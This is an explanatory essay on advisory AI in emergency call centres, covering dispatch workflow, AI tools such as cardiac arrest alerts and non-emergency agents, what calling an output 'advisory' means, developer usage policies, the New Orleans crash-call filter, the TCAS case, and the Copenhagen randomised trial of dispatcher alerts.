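# Advisory AI in emergency dispatch and other high-stakes work: who decides and who is responsible

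## How emergency calls are handled and where AI advice enters

Advisory AI is software that recommends an action to a person, who then decides whether to take it. Hospitals, police forces and insurers use such systems, as do a growing number of emergency call centres. People who sell or buy these systems usually say that the software only recommends and that the person who decides is responsible for the result. How well that description fits depends on who sees the recommendation, how fast they must act, and what else they know at that moment. Emergency dispatch is a useful case to study because the work follows a fixed order, mistakes can kill, and two randomised trials and a deployment in Seattle provide evidence on how dispatchers respond to AI advice.

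An emergency communications centre takes calls to a number such as 911, 999 or 112 and sends police, fire crews or ambulances. A call-taker questions the caller and classifies the call, and a dispatcher assigns the responders. In some centres one person does both jobs. Ramos, a police chief, writes in *Governing AI in emergency communications* that the core model has hardly changed since the 1980s: a person answers, types the details into a system, sets the priority and sends an officer. Medical calls follow the same pattern, with more questions.

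### One call, from answer to ambulance

Suppose a woman rings because her husband has collapsed. The call-taker first asks where she is, because the centre needs an address to send an ambulance. Once it has one, it can send help even if the line drops before she describes what is wrong. The phone network usually supplies an estimated position, but this can be inaccurate, so the call-taker checks it against what the caller says. In a 2025 survey of American centres, summarised by the trade site Police1, respondents put the lack of accurate caller location among their worst operational problems, along with system outages and the volume of non-emergency calls.

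In many centres, the call-taker then reads questions from a protocol, in which each answer determines the next question. Two of the questions are whether the patient is awake and whether he is breathing normally. If both answers are "no", the call-taker treats the call as a cardiac arrest and skips the rest. If the patient is awake with chest pain, the call-taker asks more questions, about his age, breathing and medical history.

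Scripts are useful under stress, but they help with only part of the work. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 25 American emergency medical clinicians, cites an earlier experiment in which paramedics treated a simulated cardiac patient under high stress. They still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, but their overall performance, communication and later recall of the case got worse. Something similar probably holds for call-takers. A script makes sure they ask about breathing, but it gives them less help in recognizing that a caller who says "yes, he's breathing" may be describing the occasional gasps of a man whose heart has stopped.

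The answers lead to a priority code, a short label for the type of problem and its urgency. The centre, or the health service above it, has decided in advance what response each code gets. A suspected cardiac arrest may call for the nearest ambulance and a fire engine with a defibrillator, both with sirens, while a twisted ankle may wait or get no ambulance. So whoever set those responses, perhaps years earlier, made much of the decision on any given call, and the call-taker's part is to assign the right code.

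The code appears on the dispatcher's screen in the computer-aided dispatch software, which holds the incident record, tracks the vehicles and typically proposes the nearest suitable ambulance. The dispatcher can accept that proposal or choose another ambulance, for instance because sending the nearest one would leave a town without cover. Dispatch centres therefore had people deciding whether to follow a machine's recommendation long before vendors offered them AI. Hou and colleagues use "AI" for systems that learn patterns from data and "automation" for fixed procedures, though they acknowledge that some products combine the two.

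Once the dispatcher assigns a vehicle, the crew receives the details by radio and on a terminal in the cab. The crew forms its first picture of the scene from those details on the way. Meanwhile, the call-taker stays on the line and tells the woman where to put her hands and how fast to press.

These steps overlap. In a grave case the dispatcher may send a vehicle as soon as there is an address and reason for alarm, and the questions continue while it drives. Targets differ between countries and centres but are roughly similar: seconds to answer the call, about a minute to reach a code, and a few more seconds to assign an ambulance if one is free. Instructions to the caller continue until the ambulance arrives. Patients with less urgent problems may wait a long time, so the dispatcher can return to the queue and reconsider.

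### Where AI enters

**Transcription and translation** appear to carry the lowest stakes. The call-taker sees the caller's words as text almost as they are spoken, with an English translation alongside if the caller is speaking another language. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists Nashville's emergency centre as a user of live transcription since June 2024. The main argument for AI translation is that it reduces delay. A rather promotional article on Police1 says one product handles more than 30 languages, and quotes a former president of NENA, the American association of 911 professionals, describing waits of several minutes for an interpreter. According to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, 90 percent of centres still depend on human interpreters or a telephone interpreting service, at four to six dollars a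 minute.

A call-taker can compare a transcript with what she heard and ask again about anything doubtful. When the tool translates from a language she does not speak, she can do little more than repeat the question and see whether the second answer fits the first. The mildest tool on the list can therefore leave a person formally in charge of information she cannot independently judge.

Next, software drafts a **call summary** of a few lines for the incident record, which the call-taker reads and either corrects or leaves unchanged. In Snohomish County, Washington, the 911 centre is helping to pilot Cora, a tool that logs notes and addresses during real calls and shows guides and possible questions for the type of emergency. KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls* reports that Cora saves dispatchers from searching a binder but does not replace the protocol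 or tell them what to say.

A call summary matters because the people who later act on it never heard the call. In *Is your dispatch center ready for the next wave*, Cottrell and Hsiung recall the criminologist Hal Pepinsky's finding that whether patrol officers reported an offence depended on how the dispatcher had described the call. When the dispatcher named no offence, officers almost never reported one. If a few words from the dispatcher had that much effect on an officer at the scene, a symptom missing from a summary could plausibly have a similar effect on an ambulance crew. Cottrell and Hsiung also worry that poorly trained call-takers will feed bad data into systems on which the whole agency has begun to rely.

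AI has gone furthest in **answering the non-emergency line**, where it begins to do more than advise. Snohomish County's virtual assistant, Ava, answers calls about matters such as noise and fireworks. KIRO 7 reports that Ava has handled more than 220,000 calls since 2024, on a line where people used to wait 10 to 15 minutes. Ava passes apparent emergencies to a person at once, and any caller can ask for one. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reported a phased, multilingual rollout at a regional centre in August, and *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) announced a similar agent for the Boulder police in October.

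On such a line the dispatcher sees only the calls that the software transfers. For the others, no person receives a recommendation or makes a decision. Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* relays a dispatcher's account of the first days of the system in Craighead County, Arkansas, when it told some callers who had been in car crashes to file a report online, although the centre's practice is to send an officer to every crash. Dispatchers there report errors to their administrators, who fix them or refer them to the programmer. Certain words, including "breathing" and "fire", send the caller straight to a human. This safeguard is sensible, but it depends on callers using those words. A caller might describe a likely stroke by saying that her father is talking strangely and one side of his face has dropped, without using either word.

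**Prompts about a suspected condition** bring AI into the emergency call itself. The software processes the audio or transcript during the call, estimates the probability of a condition such as cardiac arrest, and displays an alert when the estimate passes a threshold. The call-taker then has seconds to ask about the breathing again, start instructions for chest compressions, or dismiss the alert. She does this while typing and listening to a frightened person, with little time to assess the situation before the alert or to decide after it. Hou and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on AI suggestions when they had little time to look at the situation first, and followed them less blindly when they had enough time to decide afterwards.

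Such prompts may also become harder to tell apart from the script. APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* announces a partnership that will put the protocols of APCO, a professional body for emergency communications, into an AI assistant made by the company GovWorx. Call-takers who have learned that the next line on the screen is the approved question will see the assistant's own suggestions in the same place.

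**Advice to divert a caller** to another service, such as a nurse line, instead of sending an immediate ambulance carries even greater risk. The call-taker sees a recommendation that the patient doesn't need an ambulance, and must either offer the transfer or keep the patient in the queue for one. When a prompt wrongly suggests cardiac arrest, the crew discovers the error on arrival, but after a wrong diversion no crew arrives, so the error comes to light only if the nurse catches it or the patient gets worse and someone calls back. The term is also used more loosely. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, applies "call diversion technology" to systems that clear away calls made in error, and New Orleans began with 911 calls about road accidents. A centre that says it "uses diversion" may therefore mean that it clears duplicate reports of one crash or that it sends sick people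 to a nurse.

The **ranking of patients who are waiting for an ambulance** comes at the top. On a busy night there are more patients than ambulances. The software scores each waiting patient and sorts the list, and the dispatcher decides whether to send the next free ambulance to the first patient or to another. This use differs from the others because moving one patient up the list moves another down. The dispatcher can follow the software's order with one click, but to check the first patient's place properly she would have to read the records of several other patients too, and in most cases she has spoken to none of them.

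### Why centres adopt the tools, and how many have

Emergency call centres are short of staff. The U.S. Fire Administration's *New Survey of Emergency Communications Center Personnel Offers Insight* (2023) reported on 841 responses from North American centre staff, in which 82 percent of centres described themselves as understaffed and struggling to hire. Police1's *How AI call automation can ease the strain on 911 centers* cites second-hand figures: more than 240 million 911 calls a year in the United States, annual staff turnover between 15 and over 30 percent, and non-emergency calls making up more than 60 percent of the total in some places. The article argues for buying AI, so its figures are selective, but they fit what the centres report.

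The last of those figures explains why so many centres start with the non-emergency line. In Snohomish County, the people who answer complaints about fireworks also answer 911, so each complaint that Ava handles frees someone to take an emergency call. The other motive for using AI is strain on staff. CISA notes that supervisors in North Central Texas are testing a program that flags when a worker has taken several tragic calls or spent a long time on a very stressful one.

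The benefits on record are mostly reductions in workload. Under the heading "Proven Impact", NTIA's *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025) reports that non-emergency call volume fell by up to 40 percent at one centre, Jeffcom 911, and by 36 percent on average in Monterey County. The agency drew its conclusions from a symposium, four site visits and 14 interviews with 911 leaders, which is a reasonable way to learn what managers think of the systems they bought. But a drop in call volume measures how much less work staff have, not whether callers got the right answer. A caller whom the software wrongly sends to an online form also counts towards the drop.

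It is hard to establish how common these tools are. In 2024, fewer than a dozen localities in seven states were using or testing AI, all of them for non-emergency calls, according to a report by the news service Stateline that was relayed by NCJA, an American criminal justice association. By December 2026, 42 percent of 911 centres were "using, piloting or evaluating" AI, according to a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals that Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported for the trade site EMS1. Respondents thought that AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

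The 42 percent figure is uncertain for several reasons. Carey's summary does not name the organisation that ran the survey or explain how it recruited the 740 respondents, and people interested in AI may well be more likely to answer a survey about it. The headline refers to centres, but the respondents were individuals, so a large centre could be counted several times. "Evaluating" may mean only that a manager has watched a demonstration. The figure is decent evidence that AI is now an ordinary topic in these centres, but it does not give the share of centres where call-takers see recommendations during live emergencies, which would be more useful here.

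Vendors report higher figures. Intrado (2026), which sells 911 technology, claims that nearly half of 911 professionals already use AI. That is hard to reconcile with a survey that reached 42 percent only by including pilots and evaluations, although Intrado's figure is a share of professionals and the survey's is a share of centres, so the two need not match. The chief executive of Aurelian, the company behind Ava, told KIRO 7 that about 40 percent of departments in Washington state use it. In the 2025 survey that Police1 summarised, 86 percent of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with AI assisting in call-taking. That survey was a joint project of NENA and Carbyne, a company that sells emergency call platforms, according to NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025).

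### How to read a claim of accuracy

Vendors and researchers describe such prompts with a few measures that are easy to confuse. A hypothetical example shows how they differ. A centre takes 1,000 medical calls, and in 20 of them the patient is in cardiac arrest. Software processes every call and shows an alert for some.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 18 | 2 | 20 |
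| No cardiac arrest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that get an alert, here 18 of 20, or 90 percent. *Specificity* is the share of calls without the condition that correctly get no alert, here 931 of 980, or 95 percent. The other 49 calls without the condition each get an alert, which is called a *false alert*. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are right, here 18 of 67, or about 27 percent.

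A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity while call-takers find that nearly three in four alerts are wrong. Cardiac arrest is rare among medical calls, so a 5 percent error rate on the 980 other calls produces more alerts than the 20 real cases can. If the centre ran the same software only on calls where the caller reports an unconscious patient, 200 of 1,000 such calls might be arrests. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the software would then give 180 correct alerts and 40 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to about 82 percent. A positive predictive value measured at one centre may therefore not hold at another, or even at the same centre after it changes which calls the software processes.

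Which kind of error is worse also depends on the job. With a cardiac arrest prompt, a false alert leads to an extra question or an unnecessary ambulance, while a missed case may lead to a death. With software that flags callers as safe to divert, a false alert is the worse error because a sick person is sent to a nurse line. None of these measures shows how many of the 18 arrests the call-taker had recognised without help. If she had recognised 17, the software added one patient and 49 interruptions. If she had recognised 10, it may have added eight patients, provided she acted on the alerts.

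That proviso gives a person a role in the decision, and most descriptions of these products emphasise it. Holcomb's *SAFECOM and National Council of Statewide Interoperability Coordinators (NCSWIC) develop Artificial Intelligence* calls AI in emergency centres a "decision-support tool". Intrado goes further, stating that no AI system has the authority to dispatch resources or close an incident "without explicit human authorization". If so, the call-taker with the alert on her screen and the woman in the kitchen on the line has the formal authority to ignore the alert. She has a few seconds to decide, and such alerts are wrong more often than right. What follows from saying that she decides?

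## What it means to call an AI output advisory

Calling an AI output "advisory" can make three different claims. A dispatch centre that calls its cardiac arrest alert advisory may be making a factual claim, that the software shows the alert and the call-taker decides what to do. It may be making a prescriptive claim, that the call-taker ought to check the alert against what she hears before she acts on it. Or it may be making an allocative claim, that she is responsible if the patient dies. People who label an output advisory in a contract, a policy, a press statement or on a screen usually make all three claims at once, but any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

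### How the claims come apart

Suppose a centre tries out the alert for a month. Call-takers decide whether to use or ignore it, but nobody has to check an alert before dismissing it. Management has agreed to answer for whatever happens during the trial, so the call-takers aren't responsible for the result.

Suppose a policy requires the dispatcher to check the software's ranking of waiting patients before she sends an ambulance. With forty patients on the list and the next call already ringing, she always sends the ambulance to whoever is at the top without checking. She has a duty to check, but the software's ranking determines who gets the ambulance. If the centre never gave her time to check, most people would want an explanation from the centre.

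The allocative claim can also be true on its own. The director of a centre may answer to the county for everything an AI agent tells callers on the non-emergency line, even though she decided none of those calls and nobody expects her to review each one. NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* also describes AI as decision support, yet it quotes the 911 director of Monterey County, California, as saying that in one month the system received 9,635 calls and resolved 2,920 of them "without call-taker interaction". Someone in the county may well be responsible for those 2,920 calls even though no call-taker decided them.

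The claims also need different kinds of support. Call records can show whether the factual claim is true. They can show that a rule requiring staff to check isn't working, but they can't refute the rule, because it still applies to people who ignore it. The allocative claim is the hardest to make true by writing it down, because the people who get hurt never agreed to the wording. If a buyer asks whether dispatchers really decide, a vendor can't answer by pointing to a policy that says they must.

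### Who writes the label

The people who label an AI output advisory are rarely the ones the label names as decision-makers. A county's purchasing office can put the label into a contract by requiring that the product leave the last step to staff. The vendor's lawyers can put it into the terms of sale, where it mainly protects the vendor. Managers turn it into a work rule. Officials also say it in public, as Seattle's did when they stated that dispatchers have ultimate authority. A call-taker may have read the work rule but not the contract, which can give her more responsibility than her manager mentioned.

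Many vendors build on a general-purpose model from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI and have to accept that developer's usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, binds the end users of such products as well as the firms that build them. Its list of high-risk areas includes "setting triage or waitlist priority" and interpreting a person's symptoms for triage. The list would cover software that ranks patients waiting for an ambulance and software that advises diverting a caller to a nurse line.

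In those areas a qualified person "must meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. That person needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence where the law requires one. They also "remain[] responsible" for what is delivered or decided. Under the policy, the patient has a right to know that AI produced the recommendation. The policy makes clear prescriptive and allocative claims, but it reasonably makes no factual claim that the review takes place, since Anthropic can't see into the dispatch room. The company says it monitors use of its models, but it could hardly tell from a record of prompts and answers whether anyone thought about an answer before the ambulance left.

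An older version of Anthropic's policy made the business responsible for accuracy ("Your business is responsible"). The current text assigns that responsibility to the qualified person, who in a dispatch centre would usually be an employee. Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, an earlier notice, limited the review rule to outputs that reach consumers. The current rule has no such limit, so it also covers a recommendation that only a dispatcher sees. However, it exempts internal summaries, so a model could draft the notes that give an ambulance crew its first information about the scene without anyone having to review them under this rule.

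OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include medicine and essential government services. A year earlier, OpenAI had written "decisions" instead of "actions". The new wording covers any step that materially affects a person's safety or access to essential services. This closes a gap, because a centre might otherwise have argued that moving a patient down a list was an administrative step, not a decision. But the rule does not specify how closely the reviewer must examine the output, whether she must be able to reject it, or who is responsible for the result.

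Both developers are stricter about policing. Anthropic bars customers from using its models to "make or suggest decisions" in law enforcement, for instance about whom to investigate or arrest, so calling the output a suggestion does not exempt it. OpenAI must approve law enforcement uses in advance, and its national security principles rule out high-stakes decisions "without appropriate human judgment and accountability".

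### Disclaimers on the screen

A member of the public who asks a chatbot about her chest pain has probably read none of these documents, so she will see a label only if the answer itself includes one. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often that happens in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 commonly searched medical questions, three times each, and looked for an explicit statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for the 2022 model to 12.4 percent for the 2023 models, 7.5 percent for the 2024 models and 0.97 percent for the 2025 models. Across all the years, less than 5 percent of answers about emergencies included one.

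The fall is steep, but the starting point is weak because the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The study also reports a drop from 19.6 to 1.05 percent for answers about medical images, but the 1.05 percent figure is doubtful. The paper's own results give one of the four 2025 models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, rates between 26 and 69 percent, and a simple average of the four would be roughly 10 percent. The figures for written questions are consistent with the rates given for each model.

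More importantly, Sharma and colleagues did not count "consult your physician" as a disclaimer. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did count referrals in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They put 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025, and 97 percent of the 908 answers recommended consulting a professional. The referrals were more insistent in more urgent cases. The two teams' findings, made within a few months of each other, could therefore both be right, even though one found that disclaimers had almost vanished and the other found medical caution in nearly every answer.

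*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger study, counted disclaimers and recommendations to see a professional separately in 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health. The models disclaimed being qualified to give medical advice in 11 percent of answers and recommended seeing a professional in 85 percent. Disclaimer rates varied widely, from fewer than 2 percent of answers for 21 of the models to 91 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The 85 percent figure is uncertain, because software did the counting and human coders found such a recommendation in only 74 percent of a sample of answers. The 11 percent figure doesn't show that disclaimers have come back since 2025, because all the questions were about mental health, a topic on which older models gave many disclaimers.

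Flathers and colleagues also wrote each case in three voices: a clinician describing a patient, a relative describing a loved one, and the patient himself. When a clinician seemed to be asking, the disclaimer rate fell from 14 to 6 percent and the referral rate from 95 to 66 percent. It makes sense to refer doctors less often, but the models also gave the fewest reminders of their limits in the arrangement that people call advisory, where a trained person consults software about somebody else. A dispatch centre that wants a label next to the recommendation will have to add it.

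Even a label on the screen can be easy to miss. In the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory reported that Google plays down the warnings on the AI summaries above its search results, although the company says these summaries prompt people to seek expert advice.

### Advice, defaults, filters and instructions

Some AI outputs labeled advisory are not advice. To tell which ones are, it helps to ask what happens if the person does nothing and what happens if she disagrees.

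| | If the person does nothing | If she disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | No action follows from the output | She does something else |
| Default | The software's choice takes effect | She has to object in time |
| Filter | The software's choice takes effect | She can't, because she never sees the case |
| Instruction | She breaks a rule | She has to justify herself or face discipline |

When dispatch software proposes the nearest ambulance, the proposal is advice if the ambulance goes only after the dispatcher clicks. If the software sends it after ten seconds unless she objects, the proposal is a default. The records then don't show whether she agreed or was too busy to look, because in both cases she did nothing. Switching from advice to a default may take one change in a settings menu, and the wording on the screen can stay the same.

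A filter, like the agents on non-emergency lines, keeps some cases from the dispatcher altogether, whereas a default still leaves the case in front of her, at least in principle. A ranked list can work as both advice and a filter. It recommends an order for the three patients at the top, and the dispatcher can read their records and disagree. But if she never opens the record of the patient in thirty-fifth place, the list has in practice filtered that patient out.

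It is harder to tell when an output is an instruction, because that depends on what managers do. If a centre investigates every call-taker who departed from an alert and nobody who followed one, staff will soon learn to obey the alerts, even if the policy gives them final authority. Conversely, an output that looks like an order may be advice if staff override it freely and their managers don't mind.

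### New Orleans: a filter on the emergency line

In the summer of 2026 the Shreveport Times, a Louisiana newspaper, ran the headline "New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls instead of a human". The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar headlines, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026), and worried residents called the mayor's office. The city's emergency call agency, the Orleans Parish Communication District, was furious and published its own account, *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026).

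By that account, the AI agent takes a call only if someone has already reported a car crash, responders have been notified, all operators are busy, and the new call comes from within 200 metres of the crash. The agent tells the caller that she has reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether she is calling about the accident at that location. Any answer but "yes", in any language, returns her to the queue for a human. If she says "yes", the agent tells her that 911 knows about the accident and that she should stay on the line if she was involved or has more information, but may otherwise hang up. The agency records the call as usual. It says it has used the tool since the autumn of 2023 and has audited it heavily.

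The Orleans Parish Communication District reported in *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026) that the newspaper's parent company agreed to a new headline on 10 August and that the paper apologised the next day. The old headline falsely suggested that software had taken over the line, but the article beneath it, Tyler's *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (2026), had already explained that callers who answer "no" go to a human.

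For some callers, though, the old headline was accurate. A woman who says "yes" and hangs up has dialled 911 and spoken only to software. This happens often. IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls* gives the agency's figure that the agent handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a single crash. Operators receive no recommendation about those calls, so the tool is filtering calls rather than advising operators. The corrected article, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026), likewise describes the tool as serving to "filter non-important calls". The caller decides whether a human hears the call, but she has no training and may not know that a second crash has happened round the corner.

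Missing that second crash is the main danger. In Northeastern Global News' *911 gets an AI assist* (2026), the former flight paramedic Stephen Wood recalls treating a badly injured person when a call came in about a similar injury nearby. Human dispatchers first took it for the same incident, but someone wondered why anyone would call 20 minutes later, with helicopters already overhead, and it turned out to be a different crash. In New Orleans, the safeguard works when a caller says "no", but it does much less when a caller says "yes" because she assumes the agent means the crash in front of her. An agency spokesman told IBTimes UK that an audit of every call in the trial phase found "100 percent were processed properly", but did not say what counted as proper.

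None of this makes the tool a bad idea, and it may well save lives. The agent answers only when no operator is free, so without it the woman at the crash would have to wait, and every duplicate report from her and thirty other drivers would lengthen the wait for someone whose husband has collapsed. Karl Fasold, the agency's director, told Axios that if AI were handling something on 911 and went wrong, "someone could die", and that the agency would never take that chance. The agency already takes a small version of that chance, probably for good reasons, and it would be clearer to say so. In terms of the three claims, no one on the staff decides these calls or checks them in time to help, but the agency does openly take responsibility for them.

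### TCAS: an advisory that pilots must obey

Aviation has the opposite case, in which a trained person sees the output and has to follow it. The traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) on an airliner exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to detect whether any is getting dangerously close. It first alerts the crew to the traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other gets "descend".

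Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, a pilot must follow a resolution advisory at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This applies even if an air traffic controller has told her to do the opposite. By the test in the table, a resolution advisory is therefore an instruction, despite its name. The pilot remains in command and usually still flies the manoeuvre herself, but the prescriptive claim is reversed, because she ought not to stop and weigh the output against her own view of the traffic.

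The rule is so firm partly because of a midair collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on a July night in 2002. A Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height. A single controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Moments later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the TCAS instruction. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend and kept going when the controller repeated his instruction. The descending planes collided, killing everyone on board.

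German accident investigators found that the controller had acted too late and that the Tupolev's crew had followed his instructions instead of those from TCAS. They also blamed the rules of the time, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev operator's own manual put the controller's instructions first and described TCAS as an additional aid. So the crew treated the TCAS resolution advisory as its name suggests, as one piece of advice among others. If they had obeyed it, the two planes would have moved apart.

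The duty to comply with TCAS does not necessarily extend to other machines, because it rests on features that most dispatch software lacks. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so a pilot who departs from her advisory also undermines the one given to the other crew. She has only seconds to act, perhaps at night with nothing to see, and the equipment measures the other aircraft's approach better than she can. A call-taker facing a cardiac arrest alert is also short of time, but she can hear the breathing or ask about it again, and nobody in another control room is relying on her to follow the software's advice.

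### The case for the label

The Überlingen collision also supports the case for advisory labels, because it shows how badly things can go when people don't know in advance which instruction takes priority. A centre can settle this beforehand by stating plainly that the call-taker's judgment prevails over the alert. She then doesn't need to find a supervisor or write a justification during an emergency call. She is often the right person to decide, because she has heard the caller's voice and may know that the address is a care home where staff say "not breathing normally" of a resident with chronic lung disease.

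Calling an alert advisory also means that the dispatcher should not defer to it. If her training states that the alert may be wrong and that she must check it, she is less likely to mistake it for part of the script, and she has a reason to trust what she hears on the call when it conflicts with the screen. That training also protects her from a manager who would rather she click and move on.

Calling an AI output advisory also identifies a person as the decision-maker. Without one, if a patient dies after a wrong recommendation, the vendor and the centre can blame each other, and both can blame the software's unpredictability, until the family gives up. With a named decision-maker, at least one person has to explain what happened and knew beforehand that she might have to.

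A critic could object that dispatchers often have far less control than the label "advisory" implies. This is a serious objection to the label as a description of how dispatchers work, but it applies only partly to the label as a rule for how they should work. A rule that staff must check recommendations gives them and their union grounds to demand the time and information to do so. Dropping the label because nobody lives up to it would remove those grounds.

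The defence applies only to someone who sees the recommendation and is free to reject it. That covers a dispatcher looking at a suggestion on her screen, but not the New Orleans caller who said "yes" or the pilot with a resolution advisory. To measure how often the dispatcher would have acted differently without the recommendation, researchers can show it to some dispatchers, hide it from others and compare what they do.

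## How much advice changes what dispatchers do

The influence of an AI system is how much more often people take the recommended action when they can see the recommendation than when they can't. As a formula:

influence = P(recommended action | advice shown) − P(recommended action | advice hidden)

Here P(A | B) means the probability of A in the cases where B is true. Suppose software recommends an ambulance on each of 100 calls, and dispatchers who can see the recommendation send 90. On 100 similar calls, the software makes the same recommendation but nobody sees it, and the dispatchers send 85. The influence is 5 percentage points. The ambulance went because of the software on about five calls in a hundred, and would have gone anyway on 85.

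The 90 percent in this example is an agreement rate. It is often the only figure a centre has, because it can be calculated by comparing the software's log of recommendations with the dispatch records. A high rate may mean that dispatchers are following the software, or that they are reaching the same answer from the same facts. If software recommends an ambulance for a man who has stopped breathing, 99 percent agreement is almost no evidence that it influenced the dispatchers, because they would probably have sent one anyway.

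Advice can also have a large influence when the agreement rate is low. Suppose dispatchers follow some unusual advice only 30 percent of the time, but would take the same action 2 percent of the time without it. The advice then makes that action 28 percentage points more common, even though dispatchers reject it most of the time. Dispatchers can't reliably report this influence themselves, because once they have seen a recommendation, they can only guess what they would have done without it.

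To find the second term of the formula, a centre has to run the software and record its recommendations without showing them to staff. The simplest way is shadow mode, in which the software processes live calls in the background for, say, a month while staff work as usual. The centre then counts how often staff did what the software would have recommended. When it later switches the display on, it can compare the two periods. This comparison is imperfect because a flu wave, a new protocol or new recruits can also change what staff do from one month to the next.

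Adding a hidden-advice arm removes that weakness. Each case is randomly assigned to have the recommendation shown to the dispatcher or hidden, so both groups of cases come from the same weeks and the same staff. In the hidden half, the system runs in shadow mode alongside the live system, making recommendations that dispatchers don't see. Two randomised trials of AI advice in dispatch, one in Denmark and one in Sweden, have used this design.

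### Copenhagen: an alert for cardiac arrest

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the kind of cardiac arrest prompt described earlier. The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019 at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, which covers 1.8 million people. Newer software may be more accurate. Copenhagen's dispatchers are nurses and paramedics who question callers themselves, so the person who saw the alert had also heard the call.

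The software recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from what the caller and dispatcher had said so far. When the probability passed a threshold, a random number generator assigned the call to the intervention or control group. A conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen for calls in the intervention group, while for control calls the software logged the time of the alert and displayed nothing. Dispatchers couldn't tell whether the software was running unless an alert appeared, so they had no reason to take an empty screen as a sign that the patient wasn't in cardiac arrest.

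Dispatchers were free to ignore an alert. If they accepted it, they were instructed to immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician on board.

The researchers then used the Danish register of cardiac arrests to find the calls in which the patient had suffered one. After they excluded some special cases, such as calls where someone had started chest compressions before ringing, 654 calls remained. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1 percent) when the alert appeared and 304 of 336 (90.5 percent) when it stayed hidden, a difference of 2.6 percentage points. If the alerts had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15 percent of the time (P = .15). By the usual standard of 5 percent, the alerts had no detectable effect on recognition.

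The alerts didn't speed up recognition either, which took about 1.7 minutes from the start of the call in both groups. Dispatchers began instructions for chest compressions in 64.8 percent of calls with the alert and 61.9 percent without it, another difference that chance could easily explain.

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and regret not training them more. Noncompliance is only part of the explanation, because dispatchers who saw no alerts already recognised 90.5 percent of these arrests. Even full compliance could have added no more than 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, the gap between software and dispatchers in their earlier study, but a difference that large was impossible on the calls they ended up comparing.

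A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95 percent confidence interval of −1.6 to 6.8 percentage points for the alerts' influence. The trial therefore rules out a large absolute effect. Dispatchers would have missed few arrests without the alerts, so the trial leaves open whether the alerts helped them recognize a large share of those.

The timing is better evidence that the dispatchers held back. Dispatchers who saw an alert took another 20 seconds on average to recognise the arrest, compared with 22 seconds after the hidden alert in the control group. Those who saw the alert seem to have continued with their questions until they were satisfied. If they had acted on it at once, they would have recognised these arrests about 20 seconds sooner, and chest compressions might have started sooner too.

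### Why ignoring an alert could be reasonable

Most of the alerts in Copenhagen were wrong. The software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were cardiac arrests that count for this purpose. Its sensitivity was 85.0 percent and its specificity 97.4 percent. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, follows from those four numbers:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
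| Correct alerts | 85.0% of 1,110 | about 944 |
| Calls without an arrest | 169,049 − 1,110 | 167,939 |
| False alerts | 2.6% of 167,939 | about 4,366 |
| Positive predictive value | 944 ÷ (944 + 4,366) | 17.8% |

More than four in five of the AI's alerts were false. Dispatchers using their own judgment missed more cardiac arrests, recognizing 77.5 percent of them, but when they suspected one, they were right 55.8 percent of the time.

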